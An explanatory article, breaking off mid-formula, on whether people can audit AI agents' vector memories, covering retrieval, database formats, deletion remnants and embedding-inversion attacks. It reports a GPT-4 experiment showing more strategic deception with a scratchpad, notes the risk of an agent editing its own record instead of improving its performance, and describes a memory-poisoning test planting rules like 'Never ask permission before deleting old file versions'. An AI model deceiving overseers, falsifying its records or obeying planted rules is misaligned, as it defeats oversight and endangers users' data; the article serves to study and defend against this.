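# Can people read the vector memories of AI agents?

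## What is an agent's vector memory, and why does it matter whether people can read it?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) chooses a series of actions, such as opening files, sending messages or running code, to finish a task. The model keeps nothing between calls, so anything that should influence its next action must be in its prompt, the text that the surrounding program gives it. An agent that works for the same person for months therefore needs to store notes outside the model about what has happened so far. Many agents keep these notes in a vector store, a database that represents each note as a list of numbers and finds notes by comparing those lists.

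*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) gives three reasons to doubt that the obvious alternative, pasting the agent's whole history into every prompt, will work. Reprocessing an entire history at every step is very inefficient, an agent may eventually run for decades and outgrow any prompt, and current models already do worse when their prompts get very long. The paper is about episodic memory, an agent's record of particular events it took part in. DeChant thinks the most straightforward way to build such a memory for a language-model agent would resemble retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the current request and adds them to the prompt. A vector memory does the same with notes the agent itself has made.

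### From a sentence to a prompt

Suppose that in May a user asks an agent to delete some old drafts and says it needn't confirm each deletion this time. After the task, the program prompts the language model to record what is worth keeping, and the model writes "the user waived confirmation for the May clean-up".

The program passes that sentence to an encoder, a second neural network that turns text into an embedding, also called a vector. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred or a few thousand of them, and it is the same length for a four-word note as for a full paragraph. Developers train encoders to give texts with similar meanings similar lists, but they don't assign a meaning to each number. An embedding is informative only when compared with others from the same encoder.

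The vector store then saves an entry containing the embedding, metadata such as the date and, in many systems, the original sentence.

Some weeks later the user types "delete old files quickly". This text is now the query. The program sends it through the same encoder, and the store compares the resulting embedding with the ones it holds. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a query $q$ and an entry $e$, each a list of $n$ numbers,

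$$\cos(q,e)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i e_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If both embeddings have length 1, the denominator is 1, so the score is the sum of the products in the numerator.

The store sorts the entries by score. Top-k retrieval returns the k entries with the highest scores, where k is a number the developer picks, such as five or ten. The program copies the text of those entries into the prompt next to the user's request, and the language model writes the next action. The vectors are used only for the search, and entries outside the top k don't affect the prompt.

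### A memory with four entries

A two-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. In two dimensions, a single angle specifies a vector of length 1, so the whole memory fits in a small table. The query "delete old files quickly" is at 25°. All the angles are invented for illustration, and real embeddings have far more than two dimensions.

| Entry | Text | Angle | Gap to query | Cosine similarity |
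|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the user waived confirmation for the May clean-up | 10° | 15° | 0.966 |
| B | ask before deleting anything in the billing folder | 50° | 25° | 0.906 |
| D | the billing folder moved in June | 70° | 45° | 0.707 |
| C | the user likes short replies | 120° | 95° | −0.087 |

Entry A has the coordinates (0.985, 0.174) and the query has (0.906, 0.423), so entry A's score is 0.985 × 0.906 + 0.174 × 0.423 ≈ 0.966.

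With k = 1, A is the only memory in the prompt. The model sees that the user waived confirmation for an earlier job, but not that there is a folder where it should ask first. The agent could then delete a year of invoices without asking, even though its memory contains a plain-English instruction to ask.

Small changes alter which entries reach the prompt. Setting k = 2 brings in B, and so can a different query. A and B lie at 10° and 50°, so they tie for a query at 30°, while a query at 32° would score 0.951 against B and 0.927 against A. Adding a word or two to the request might be enough to shift it that far. Entry C comes last even though the user's preference for short replies bears on nearly every message the agent will write, including its answer to this request. This happens because the score measures how closely an entry resembles the words of the request, which is different from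 how useful the entry is in answering it.

### Entries, vectors and selection

Someone who asks whether people can read such a memory could be asking any of three questions.

Can a person read the entries? Here anybody can, since there are four of them and they are in English.

People can't read the vectors directly. Nobody could tell from entry A's vector, (0.985, 0.174), that the entry is about a waived confirmation. However, researchers have trained models that recover text from embeddings with some success.

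To tell which entries the agent will use, an auditor (anyone who inspects the memory to learn what the agent has on record or why it acted as it did) needs the query, the encoder, the value of k and the scores of all the competing entries. The auditor can't tell from B's wording alone that B will rank below A.

A person can know what the entries say without knowing which one a search will return, or the reverse. Someone who had read all four entries would still have guessed wrong about the invoices, and an operator who kept a log of the scores but threw away the text could prove that A came top without knowing what A was about. Which kind of knowledge matters depends on who needs it. A user who wonders what an agent has noted down about her needs the entries. An examiner who receives a copy of the database with the text stripped out has only the vectors. The operator who has to explain the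 deletion to an angry customer needs to know what the search returned that afternoon, which even a complete printout of the memory won't show.

### The case for memory in plain language

In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that agents with a memory made of sentences are easier to interpret than other AI systems. Their "language agents" are built around a language model, with one or more files of sentences that serve as beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The program around the model determines how each sentence is used, so the model plans how to achieve the listed goals based on the listed observations. A person can find out what the agent's goals are by reading the list. They contrast this with Gato, a single neural network that handles text, images and games and has no such list.

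The main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a written backstory and accumulates a "memory stream" of observations in ordinary English. The program also prompts the language model for broader conclusions about the inhabitant's values and relationships, and adds them to the stream along with a plan for each day. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking the neighbors for their votes.

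None of this makes the language model itself transparent, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim that it does. They compare agents with people. Neurons are about as hard to read as the parameters of a neural network, but we still explain people's actions by citing their beliefs and desires, and investigators of hiring discrimination or police violence work with such explanations.

Their argument depends heavily on readability. If the language model inside an agent somehow developed its own goals and pursued them through the agent over several weeks, it would have to leave notes in the agent's memory, because its weights don't change while the agent runs, and "information stored in this way would not be secret." They also use this point to estimate the risk that humans lose control of an artificial general intelligence, given that someone builds one. They start from probabilities that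 Joseph Carlsmith gave in 2021, whose product is about 10%. Because plain-language storage makes power-seeking agents easier to detect and disable, they cut one of the factors (the chance that power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity) from 0.4 to 0.04. Together with their other reductions, this lowers the product to about 0.05%. If that factor alone were restored to 0.4, the product would be about 0.5%.

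These numbers are illustrative, and a milder version ends at 1.9%. But in the stronger version, readable memory lowers the final figure by a factor of ten, and memory that people can read only in part would lower it by less.

The claim needs a qualification even in Smallville. A memory stream gets long and unwieldy, so the program uses the language model to score how important each memory is and to pick out the ones that are relevant at the moment. Reading the stream therefore shows what an inhabitant's next plan might draw on, but not which memories a given plan did draw on. The essay doesn't treat identifying those memories as a separate problem.

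One commenter on the version that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted to a forum asked how much of a planner's beliefs and desires text can capture, since a human strategist also relies on knowledge stored in her brain, most of which she never writes down. The commenter wanted to know whether language agents would plan well. Auditors have a related concern, because an agent's plans also depend on what its language model learned in training, and none of that is in the memory file.

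Another reader argued that the words in an agent's memory may not have their ordinary English meaning for the agent. BabyAGI, an early agent, keeps a queue of tasks. A programmer could wrap that queue in a function that stores the opposite of each task and flips it back when the agent retrieves it. The agent would behave as before, but its memory would contain an instruction not to write a poem whenever it was about to write one, and an auditor who trusted the English would be wrong every time.

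The two philosophers accepted the example but denied that it undermines their view. They replied that they had meant that, for any particular agent, one can use its architecture to work out a translation between the stored text and what the text does. They said this is enough for interpretability, even if stored sentences don't always carry their ordinary meaning. For the doctored BabyAGI, the translation is "negate everything". They agreed that their safety claims would need empirical checking.

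This seems right about the reversed queue, where anyone with the source can find the few lines of code that do the reversing. But someone now has to read the program as well as the memory file. A vector memory makes the auditor's job harder still. Its encoder in a sense translates sentences into lists of numbers, but it is a trained network with a huge number of parameters, and we have to find out by experiment how well anyone can run it backwards. The reply is also only about what the stored text means. Even a perfect translation of entry B wouldn't tell the auditor whether A outranks it.

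### DeChant's four principles

DeChant is warier of agent memory, which is partly why he wants people to be able to read it. To keep up a deception over many steps, an agent needs a record of what it did and what it told people about it. DeChant cites an experiment in which researchers pressured GPT-4 to perform an illegal act in a simulation. The model strategically deceived people about three times as often when it had a text scratchpad, a crude sort of memory, as when it didn't. Innocent memories can cause trouble too. A household robot could record that its owner went next door to borrow sugar. When somebody later asks it to bake cookies, it might walk into the neighbor's apartment because the record didn't mention asking permission.

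DeChant's concern about the combined effect of several memories applies directly to retrieval. Language models learn from examples in their prompts, and researchers have shown that enough of the wrong examples can override a model's safety training. A handful of recalled episodes, which the program assembles on the fly, could have the same effect, by accident or by design. Each episode might look harmless on its own, in which case an auditor who read the store entry by entry would find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from the combination.

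Memory also has benefits. It can serve as a log of what an agent did while nobody was watching, and DeChant points out that explaining why an agent did something requires an accurate history of what it did. An agent's own past is also unusually easy to withhold from it, because that history exists mainly in its memory, while general knowledge is all over the internet.

From these risks and benefits DeChant derives four principles. Users should be able to interpret an agent's memories. They should be able to add and delete them. The memories should be in a format that users can isolate and detach from the rest of the system. And the agent should not be able to edit its memories once it has made them, since an agent whose reward depends on its own report of its performance might otherwise find it easier to improve the record than the performance. (DeChant concedes some tension between letting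 users edit freely and wanting memories left intact.)

Entries in a vector store are easy to delete and to detach from the model because they sit in a separate database. An operator can remove one entry without disturbing the others, which no one can reliably do with a fact in a model's weights. But any notes the agent derived from the deleted entry remain.

DeChant allows two kinds of interpretability. Memories are directly interpretable if they are in a form people already understand, such as video, images or natural language. Raw records, especially video, may be too bulky to store and search, so DeChant expects developers to compress them into smaller representations, which would have to be indirectly interpretable. Memories are indirectly interpretable if they can yield accurate information that is complete and relevant to what the user wants to monitor. A system might produce plain-language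 summaries, including some that cover only dangerous or otherwise worrying actions. It should also answer questions that span several episodes, such as DeChant's example "what was different this time?", and questions about whether the agent has ever done a certain thing, and when.

Completeness seems to be the hardest requirement for a vector memory to meet. Suppose the auditor of the four-entry store asks what the user has said about confirming deletions. A correct answer needs both A and B, because each limits the other. If the auditor's question goes through the same top-k search that the agent uses, with k = 1, the search will miss one of them, and the answer will be accurate and relevant but misleading. With four entries, the auditor can read them all. With a few hundred thousand, she will have to search, so the ranking will determine what she finds as well as what the agent acts on.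 DeChant proposes this test as a goal for designers and doesn't measure any existing system against it.

### A memory that people certify and then freeze

Nguyen, Desai and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built something close to what advocates of readable memory have in mind in *VERIFICAGENT*. Their computer-using agents worked in the online versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, looking at screenshots and then clicking and typing as a person would.

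The procedure has three stages. In the learning stage, the agent starts with notes written by experts and an empty memory, then works through practice tasks drawn from a set of 50. After each attempt, an analyzer compares the plan with the result and writes down lessons, which the program merges into the memory. In the oversight stage, human experts review the memory and correct or delete entries, helped by software that highlights phrases likely to be wrong. In the final stage, the agent is put to use and plans from the experts' notes and the reviewed memory, which no longer changes.

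On 36 PowerPoint tasks, OpenAI's computer-use-preview model succeeded 25% of the time with no memory, 47.2% with the memory it had learned and 52% with the corrected memory. Most of the gain came before any person had checked the memory. Correcting it added only about two successes, which is thin evidence for the claim that veracity made the difference. The other agent, ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5-7B, went from 0% to 40% on only ten Excel tasks.

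The security test better illustrates why a readable memory is useful. Nguyen and colleagues wrote 60 malicious instructions, each meant to plant a lasting rule in the agent's memory through a single chat message. The automatic filters stopped all but 13, and human reviewers caught the rest, including "Never ask permission before deleting old file versions". Reviewers probably could not have caught that rule by looking at its embedding. However, the test counted an attack as successful only if the planted text survived to within two character edits, so a rule that was stored in quite different words but kept its meaning would have counted as a failed attack.

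In an internal study, experienced annotators took about 7 minutes to review a memory of 50 entries with the highlighting tool, compared with about 60 minutes with a spreadsheet, though these times don't show whether the faster reviewers missed more. At the faster rate of about 8.4 seconds per entry, one reviewer would need about two hours and twenty minutes to check a thousand new entries a day, and the team expects that a deployed assistant may produce thousands. Freezing the memory would limit the reviewing, but the agent would then stop learning from the people it works for, which is a large part of the purpose of long-term memory.

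With the corrected memory, the planner had the right knowledge available but still drew up the wrong steps in 39% of the remaining failures for OpenAI's model and 42% for ByteDance's. In the rest, the plan was sound but the agent failed to carry it out. These results don't support the team's description of the verified memory as a "frozen safety contract" that later actions must satisfy. The analysis also doesn't measure how good the reviewing was, because the team defined a reviewed memory as having no gaps in its knowledge.

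VerificAgent also has an advantage that a vector memory lacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' description, the planner receives the whole frozen memory without a search step, so the language model gets everything the reviewers approved. This is feasible when the memory is fairly small. If a much larger memory were filtered by a top-k search, the reviewers could approve every entry and the planner might still never receive one such as "ask before deleting anything in the billing folder".

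## Do vector stores keep the original text?

Most vector stores that agents use as memory keep the original text, because the language model needs words and the program can't simply run the encoder backwards to get them from a vector. Once the search has picked an entry, the program has to get the entry's text from the vector store, a second database or the user's own computer.

LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software, handles search results from Chroma, a vector database. It turns each result into a document with the entry's text, metadata and identifier, along with the distance between the entry and the query. The result doesn't normally include the vector.

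The same holds in a more elaborate design, *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which helps a language model judge whether other agents behaved safely by showing it similar past cases. Each entry holds the log of one case, three short descriptions that the model wrote (the setting, the risk and what the agent did), and a vector for each of these four texts. The search finds the cases with the most similar logs and then re-ranks them by their descriptions. Only text goes into the prompt, namely the selected cases and some written reasoning about each.

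### What one record holds

Weaviate makes a vector database and also offers Engram, a memory service for agents. The table shows the fields of an Engram record, as given in Weaviate's *Memories*, with invented values for entry A from the four-entry memory.

| Field | Contents | Value for entry A |
|---|---|---|
| id | unique identifier | m-0417 |
| content | the text of the memory | the user waived confirmation for the May clean-up |
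| topic | the category it belongs to | UserKnowledge |
| group | the memory group, which defines how Engram processed it | default |
| project_id | the project it belongs to | office-assistant |
| user_id | the user it belongs to, if it is tied to one | user-12 |
| properties | custom labels, such as the conversation | conversation_id: c-88 |
| created_at | time of creation | 14 May 2026, 09:30 |
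| updated_at | time of the last change | 14 May 2026, 09:30 |
| score | relevance score, in search results only | none until a search returns the entry |

Anyone who can open this record can read the memory and see whose it is and how old it is. Engram embeds the text automatically, but the listed fields don't include the vector. The score appears only when somebody searches.

General-purpose databases leave the choice of whether to store the text more to the developer. According to Chroma's *Adding Data*, a record needs an identifier and a document, an embedding or both. If the developer supplies only text, Chroma computes the embedding. If the developer supplies only an embedding, the record contains no text, and the identifier has to be used to find the document, which is stored elsewhere. Chroma recommends this for very large items such as high-resolution images and videos.

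Qdrant calls its records "points". Each point is a vector with an additional "payload". In one of Qdrant's examples, the point has the identifier 3, a vector of three numbers, and a payload containing the color blue. The payload can hold a memory's text, but a developer has to put it there.

In an SQL database, the developer designs the table. Turso, which makes one such database, publishes a layout for agent memory that requires text in every row. The other columns hold an embedding of 384 numbers, each compressed to one byte, and the memory's category, its date, the task that produced it, the time it was last retrieved and the number of retrievals. The embedding column may be empty, and the suggested search skips rows where it is, so the table could contain a readable note that the search never returns.

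FAISS, a search library from Meta, works only with vectors and identifiers. According to the Faiss documentation, a search with its ID-map index returns distances and labels. LlamaIndex, another toolkit for language-model programs, provides two connectors to FAISS, and a code comment in LlamaIndex's *Faiss* reads "we do not store text in Faiss". The basic connector numbers entries in the order they arrive. Someone who got hold of the saved index could tell that entry 2 is close to entry 7, but would need another file to find out what either was about.

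Many developers write to these databases through a memory layer, a program that decides what to store. Mem0's *Vector Databases vs. Memory Layers for AI Agents* describes one that can run on top of Qdrant, Chroma, Pinecone, FAISS, pgvector (which adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database) and others. A language model extracts facts from the conversation before anything reaches the database. If a new fact contradicts a stored one, Mem0 updates the old record. A user who says "I prefer Python" and six weeks later "I switched to Rust" ends up with one memory, "prefers Rust, formerly Python".

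That memory is readable, but it is a language model's summary rather than the user's own words, and an auditor couldn't tell from the memory alone if the model had misunderstood her. A developer who puts raw conversation into a database such as Pinecone keeps the original wording, along with the greetings and both contradictory statements. Mem0 sells the alternative and so has a reason to emphasize this clutter, but it is right that a plain vector database doesn't detect contradictions. An auditor may also need the clutter as evidence of what was said. Mem0 does advertise timestamped records and an audit trail of how facts changed, which would recover some of what an update replaces.

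### When the service keeps only vectors

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, stores vectors without the original text. Its index covers the user's source code rather than past events, but its agents search it just as they would search stored notes. The company has described this arrangement in detail.

According to Cursor's *安全*, the Chinese edition of its security page, the editor computes a hash of every file, a short value that changes whenever the contents do. Every ten minutes, Cursor compares these hashes with the server's copy and uploads only the files that have changed. The server splits them into chunks and computes an embedding for each. It stores each embedding, along with the chunk's line range and an obfuscated file path, in Turbopuffer, a vector database hosted on Google Cloud servers in the United States. It also caches each embedding on Amazon's servers, indexed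 by the chunk's hash.

When the user asks a question, the server embeds it, and Turbopuffer returns the obfuscated paths and line ranges of the nearest chunks. The editor then reads those lines from the user's disk and sends them to the server, which uses them to answer. Cursor says that neither its servers nor Turbopuffer store code in plain text for users in privacy mode. It wrote in 2025 that "all plaintext code ceases to exist after the life of the request." The exception is the optional Cloud Agents feature. According to Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance*, the company keeps encrypted copies of a repository while an agent works on it.

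The editor obfuscates a path by splitting it at slashes and dots and encrypting each piece with a key that stays on the user's computer. Some of the folder structure remains visible. An examiner with a copy of the Turbopuffer data might learn that a file is three folders deep and that a chunk covers lines 40 to 62. The examiner would also have the vector for those lines, but none of the code.

Cursor tells business customers that the vectors "can't be reverse-engineered back to source code". Its security page is more cautious and more reliable. There, Cursor acknowledges that academics have reversed embeddings in some cases. It considers the attack fairly difficult in its own case, but concedes that an intruder in the vector database could learn something about the code. The page immediately reminded the programmer Simon Willison (2025) of research on recovering text from embeddings.

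This arrangement works because the code already exists on the user's machine. An agent's own notes have no such copy unless the program saves one. If a developer embedded the notes and deleted every copy of the text, the program could still detect that something similar had come up before, but it would have no text to put in the prompt.

### When the text and the vector come apart

An auditor who reads a record can't be sure that its vector came from its text, because databases don't necessarily check. When a developer supplies both, Chroma stores them as they are. An earlier version of Chroma's *Add Data* instructions warned that in this case there is "no guarantee" that the embedding belongs to the document. OceanBase's *DML Operations*, the manual for another database, describes the same behavior, even when the developer has set up an encoder. Its example pairs the sentence "This is a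 document" with the vector [0.1, 0.2, 0.3]. The numbers are obviously placeholders, but they show that the database accepts the developer's vector without checking it against the text.

A mismatch is most likely when someone edits the text but leaves the old vector in place. Suppose the user changes entry C in the four-entry memory from "the user likes short replies" to "never delete invoices". If its vector stays at 120°, its similarity to "delete old files quickly" is still −0.087, and C still ranks last. An auditor who read the clear prohibition in the memory would wrongly conclude that the agent retrieves it whenever somebody asks for a deletion.

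Chroma prevents this in the ordinary case by computing a new embedding when an update contains new text but no embedding, according to its *Update Data*. Turso advises developers to delete a wrong memory and insert a corrected one with its own embedding, which also avoids the problem. But in a table like Turso's, an ordinary SQL command that changed only the text column would leave the old vector unchanged. The documentation shows that mismatches can happen, but not how often they do.

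A correction can also fail to take effect. If a program adds a record to Chroma under an identifier already in use, Chroma ignores the new record without raising an error, whereas OceanBase raises one. An auditor who saw only the program's request to save the correction would think the agent had the new version, but Chroma would still hold the old one.

Changing the encoder could affect the whole memory at once. Chroma rejects an embedding whose length differs from those already in the collection, so switching from 384 numbers to 1,536 fails immediately. If both encoders produce 384 numbers, the length check won't detect the switch. The new encoder would then process new queries, while existing notes kept their old vectors, and the scores between them would mean very little. The old notes would still be readable, and an auditor would assume that searches rank them on the same basis as newer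 ones. This follows from how embeddings work, and Chroma's instructions for adding data don't discuss it.

An auditor may also misread an entry that is only part of a longer text. Cursor splits files into chunks before embedding them, and developers commonly do the same with documents. For example, the entry "no need to ask before deleting" might come from the middle of a page headed "Rules for the test server". An auditor who reads only that chunk will take it for a general permission, and so may the agent. If the store holds only an identifier that leads to the whole page, the auditor may wrongly assume that the agent saw the heading, when the program gave it only the chunk.

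Cursor stores line numbers in place of the text, and they refer to a file that the user keeps editing. Inserting five lines at the top shifts a chunk from lines 40–62 to lines 45–67, but the server may have the old range for up to ten minutes, or longer if an upload fails. A search during that time might lead the editor to the wrong lines, though Cursor may well have a safeguard against this.

LlamaIndex's published code can also return the wrong text for a vector. Its second FAISS connector, unlike the basic one, can delete entries, and it numbers each new vector by counting how many the index currently holds. Suppose the agent stores notes A, B, C and D, numbered 0 to 3, and D records where the billing folder went. If the operator deletes B, the count falls to three, so the next note also gets the number 3. The lookup table now links that number to the new note, but D's vector is still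 in the index under the same number. If the new note is "the user is on holiday until Monday", a question about the billing folder will match D's vector and bring back the holiday note. An auditor who found D in the text store would wrongly conclude that the agent could look up where the folder was. This comes from following the code by hand, and LlamaIndex doesn't describe it as a known fault.

### What remains after a deletion

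When an agent deletes a memory, searches stop returning it, but its vector can stay on the disk for longer. Many vector databases arrange their entries in a graph called HNSW, in which each vector is linked to some of its nearest neighbors. A search follows these links toward the query instead of comparing it with every entry. Removing a vector means repairing the links that ran through it, so the software often just marks the entry as deleted.

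Qdrant delays removing deleted records, and says that many other databases do too. It marks a deleted record, ignores it in later queries and removes it when a clean-up process rebuilds that part of the storage. Qdrant says immediate removal would mean slow disk operations during queries, but that marked records can build up over time.

*Ghost Vectors* (2026), a paper on vectors that remain after deletion, describes systems in which deletion sets a flag in the metadata and doesn't modify the index file. FAISS's standard HNSW index has no delete function, so its vectors accumulate indefinitely. The paper also points out that an operator may take the database's reply to a delete command as sufficient evidence that the data is gone. European data protection law gives people a right to erasure "without undue delay", and the paper argues that current designs may violate it. This legal argument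 seems weaker against a database that eventually removes deleted vectors than against one that never does.

An auditor who looks through the memory after such a deletion will find nothing. The entry can no longer influence the agent through a search, but anyone who copies the index file still gets the vector and might recover some of the text from it. The auditor may therefore be wrong to conclude that the information no longer exists.

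LlamaIndex's basic FAISS connector has not yet implemented deletion, so a delete request returns an error. If a program ignored the error and deleted the text from its own database, the vector would stay in the index, and a later search could return a number that no longer matches any text.

Deleted data can also remain in backups. When a user deletes her account, Cursor deletes the data at once, but some backups last up to 30 days. For a single deleted file, *Securely indexing large codebases* (Stribling, 2026) explains that Cursor's server removes any entry that no longer exists in the user's copy. Neither description gives a time limit for keeping that file's cached embeddings.

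### Who can open the store

People can read a memory in plain English only if they have access to it. Turso's design keeps the whole memory in one file on the local machine, so a user who runs her own agent can open it with ordinary SQL tools. If she uses a company's assistant, she sees only what the company chooses to show. Engram's user_id field would make it easy for a developer to build a page that lists one person's memories, but the record format doesn't require one. DeChant's principle that users should be able to interpret an agent's memories therefore requires such a page as well as legible entries.

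Access also varies within the operator's company. Cursor gives its staff only the infrastructure access their work requires. Large customers can arrange for Cursor to encrypt their embeddings with a key that the customer controls.

Cursor reuses one person's index to get a teammate started quickly. According to Stribling, copies of the same codebase within an organization are 92% similar on average. To prevent leaks, the teammate's editor uploads hashes of its files, and the server drops any search result from a file whose hash isn't among them. Two people can therefore get different results when they search the same index with the same question.

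Outside examiners have the least access. Customers can request Cursor's SOC 2 Type II report (an independent audit of a company's security controls) and a summary of the penetration test it commissions at least once a year. Both cover how well Cursor protects the data, but neither gives an examiner access to a particular user's index. To read one search result, an examiner would need the entry from Cursor's servers, as well as the source file and the key that decrypts the file's path, which are both on the user's computer.

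## How can text be recovered from an embedding?

An auditor may have a vector but no text, either because the service never stored the text or because someone deleted only the text. Recovering the text from the vector is called embedding inversion. Most researchers who study it treat it as a privacy attack, in which an intruder has copied a vector database and tries to read it, but an auditor could use the same methods.

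### The inversion problem

Anyone with access to the encoder can check a guess at the hidden text by embedding the guess and comparing the result with the stored vector. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, use this to define the problem. For an encoder $\phi$ and a stored embedding $e$, they look for

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{x}\,\cos(\phi(x),e)$$

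which is the text $x$ whose own embedding has the highest cosine similarity to $e$. They assume that different texts almost never share an embedding, so a similarity of exactly 1 means that the guess is right.

That assumption would fail badly for the two-dimensional vectors of the four-entry memory, because a huge number of sentences would have to share each angle. Real embeddings can hold much more information. Specifying 32 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 30,000 takes about 476 bits, while an embedding of 768 32-bit numbers has 24,576 bits. This doesn't prove that the encoder uses those bits to give different texts different embeddings, but Morris and colleagues found no sign in their experiments that shared embeddings were a problem.

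Trying every possible text would take far too long. With the same vocabulary, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ possible ten-token notes, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 2 × 10²⁸ years. For 32 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴³ possibilities.

The search is manageable for two reasons. Almost all of those sequences are gibberish, which a language model can avoid proposing. A near miss also usually scores higher than an unrelated sentence, so a program can improve a guess step by step.

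### From loose words to sentences

In the earliest work, Song and Raghunathan (2020) trained models to predict which words a text contained, without any search. Chen, Xu and Bjerva report in *ALGEN* (2025) that this recovered more than half of the words but not their order. From entry A of the four-entry memory, an auditor might get "user", "confirmation" and "May", but would not know whether the user had demanded confirmation or waived it.

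In 2023, Li, Xu and Song published the generative embedding inversion attack (GEIA), which produces whole sentences. According to *ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026), GEIA puts the embedding where the first token would normally go in a language model with GPT-2's architecture, and trains the model to write out the original sentence one token at a time.

The sentences are fluent but not necessarily accurate. Morris and colleagues ran both approaches on 32-token passages from Wikipedia, and neither recovered a single passage exactly. They also measured token F1, which scores the overlap between the recovered and original tokens from 0 to 100, regardless of order. The loose words scored 51 and the GEIA-style sentences 47. An auditor might well trust the sentences more, although they overlapped slightly less with the original.

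### How vec2text works

Morris and colleagues' method, vec2text, guesses the text and then repeatedly corrects the guess. It needs a large set of texts paired with their embeddings from the encoder before the attack, and a way to send the encoder new texts and get their embeddings back during it.

The first experiment used 5 million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens and embedded with GTR-base, an openly available encoder. A language model trained on the pairs of passages and embeddings learned to write a text when given its embedding. This model supplies the first guess.

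The program then embeds the guess. A second model, the corrector, receives the stored embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. Because a language model processes a sequence of tokens, a small network converts each of the three vectors into 16 token-like inputs, so the corrector receives 80 inputs for a 32-token guess. The corrector writes a new version of the text, the program embeds it, and the cycle repeats.

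The corrector uses the difference between the vectors to work out how the guess is off. Entry A's vector is (0.985, 0.174). If the first guess were "the user confirmed the May schedule" and its embedding were at 30°, or (0.866, 0.5), the difference would be (0.119, −0.326). A person couldn't tell from those numbers how to edit the guess, but the corrector was trained on millions of guesses with their differences and the right answers, and learned which edits tend to go with which differences.

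One example in the paper is a sentence about the German painter Nabo Gass. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong year and town of birth, and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the stored one. The second guess had the right year and added that he is a painter and glass artist, but it still had the wrong day and an invented town. The third was missing only a comma, and the fourth matched the original exactly. The second and third guesses both scored 0.99, so an auditor couldn't have told from the rounded score which one had the right birthday.

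A single chain of corrections can get stuck, so vec2text can also keep several guesses at once. If it keeps $b$ guesses, it writes $b$ corrections of each, embeds all $b^2$ corrections, and keeps the $b$ closest to the stored vector. Morris and colleagues' widest search kept 8 guesses in each of 50 rounds, which takes up to 3,200 calls to the encoder for one passage.

They repeated the experiment with text-embedding-ada-002, an encoder OpenAI offers through its API, and with web passages from Microsoft's MS MARCO collection. The table shows the percentage of texts they recovered exactly.

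| Encoder and source | Average length | First guess only | 50 corrections | 50 corrections with search | Token F1 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% | 99 |
| ada-002, web passages | 31.8 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% | 96 |
| ada-002, web passages | 80.9 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 84 |

Nearly all of the success comes from the corrections and the search. Longer passages are much harder to recover exactly. At about 81 tokens, most of the words were still right, but only about one passage in twelve was recovered verbatim. The first two rows differ in training text as well as encoder, so they don't show that ada-002 is harder to invert than GTR.

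Two further tests show that vec2text depends heavily on being able to query the encoder to measure how far off each guess is, but little on the first guess itself. In the first test, a corrector that received the embedding of each guess recovered 52% of 32-token passages exactly after 50 rounds without the wider search, while one that saw only the words of the guess recovered 4.2%. In the second, Morris and colleagues replaced the first guess with random tokens. After 20 rounds, the exact-match rate was 50%, compared with 51.6% from a proper first guess.

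The passages in those tests came from the same collections as the training text. On 15 other collections, from the BEIR search benchmarks, the results again depended mostly on length. Questions from Quora, which average about 16 tokens, were recovered exactly 66% of the time. For news articles that filled the 128-token limit, token F1 was 51.5, no better than the 2020 method, which recovered only loose words, scored on short passages. Agents' notes are often single sentences, which are easier to recover than long passages.

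Training a vec2text model takes modest time and money. The slowest model took about two days to train on four graphics cards, and embedding 5 million documents of 70 tokens each cost $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices. But each model works for only one encoder, so an auditor may have to train a new one to inspect a different store.

*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) removes the repeated calls to the encoder. It uses a masked diffusion model, which starts with every position in the text blank and fills them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The model receives the stored embedding as an extra input on each pass, so it needs only the vector to recover the text. As with vec2text's first model, someone must first train it for the encoder.

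### Inversion without a trained model for each encoder

ZSinvert, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, avoids training a new model for every encoder, but the auditor must still be able to query the encoder that produced the stored vector. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes the procedure. A general-purpose language model writes a rough draft from an open-ended prompt, while the program embeds the candidate texts and continues with those closest to the stored vector. The program then paraphrases and corrects the draft several times, each time choosing the versions whose embeddings move closer to the stored vector. The correction component isn't tied to any encoder, so an auditor could reuse it on stores that use different encoders.

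This is more convenient than vec2text, but the language model wasn't trained on how this particular encoder responds to small changes in wording. It therefore works by trial and error, and the result is usually closer to a paraphrase than to the original sentence. ZSinvert's output for some corporate emails, in a harder setting than it was built for, appears below.

### A few text-embedding pairs

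Chen and colleagues designed ALGEN for cases where an auditor has no access to the encoder but knows the text of some entries. It is based on the idea that different encoders arrange texts in broadly similar ways, so a simple formula can convert one encoder's vectors into another's.

The auditor first picks an encoder of her own and trains a decoder that turns its embeddings into text. She can do this with public text and never needs the operator's encoder. Next she takes the texts that she knows from the store and embeds them with her own encoder. Each one now has two vectors, $e_V$ from the store and $e_A$ from her encoder. ALGEN looks for the matrix $W$ that brings the first as close as possible to the second over all $b$ pairs:

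$$\min_W \sum_{i=1}^{b}\left\|e_A^{\,i}-e_V^{\,i}W\right\|^2,\qquad W=(E_V^{\top}E_V)^{-1}E_V^{\top}E_A$$

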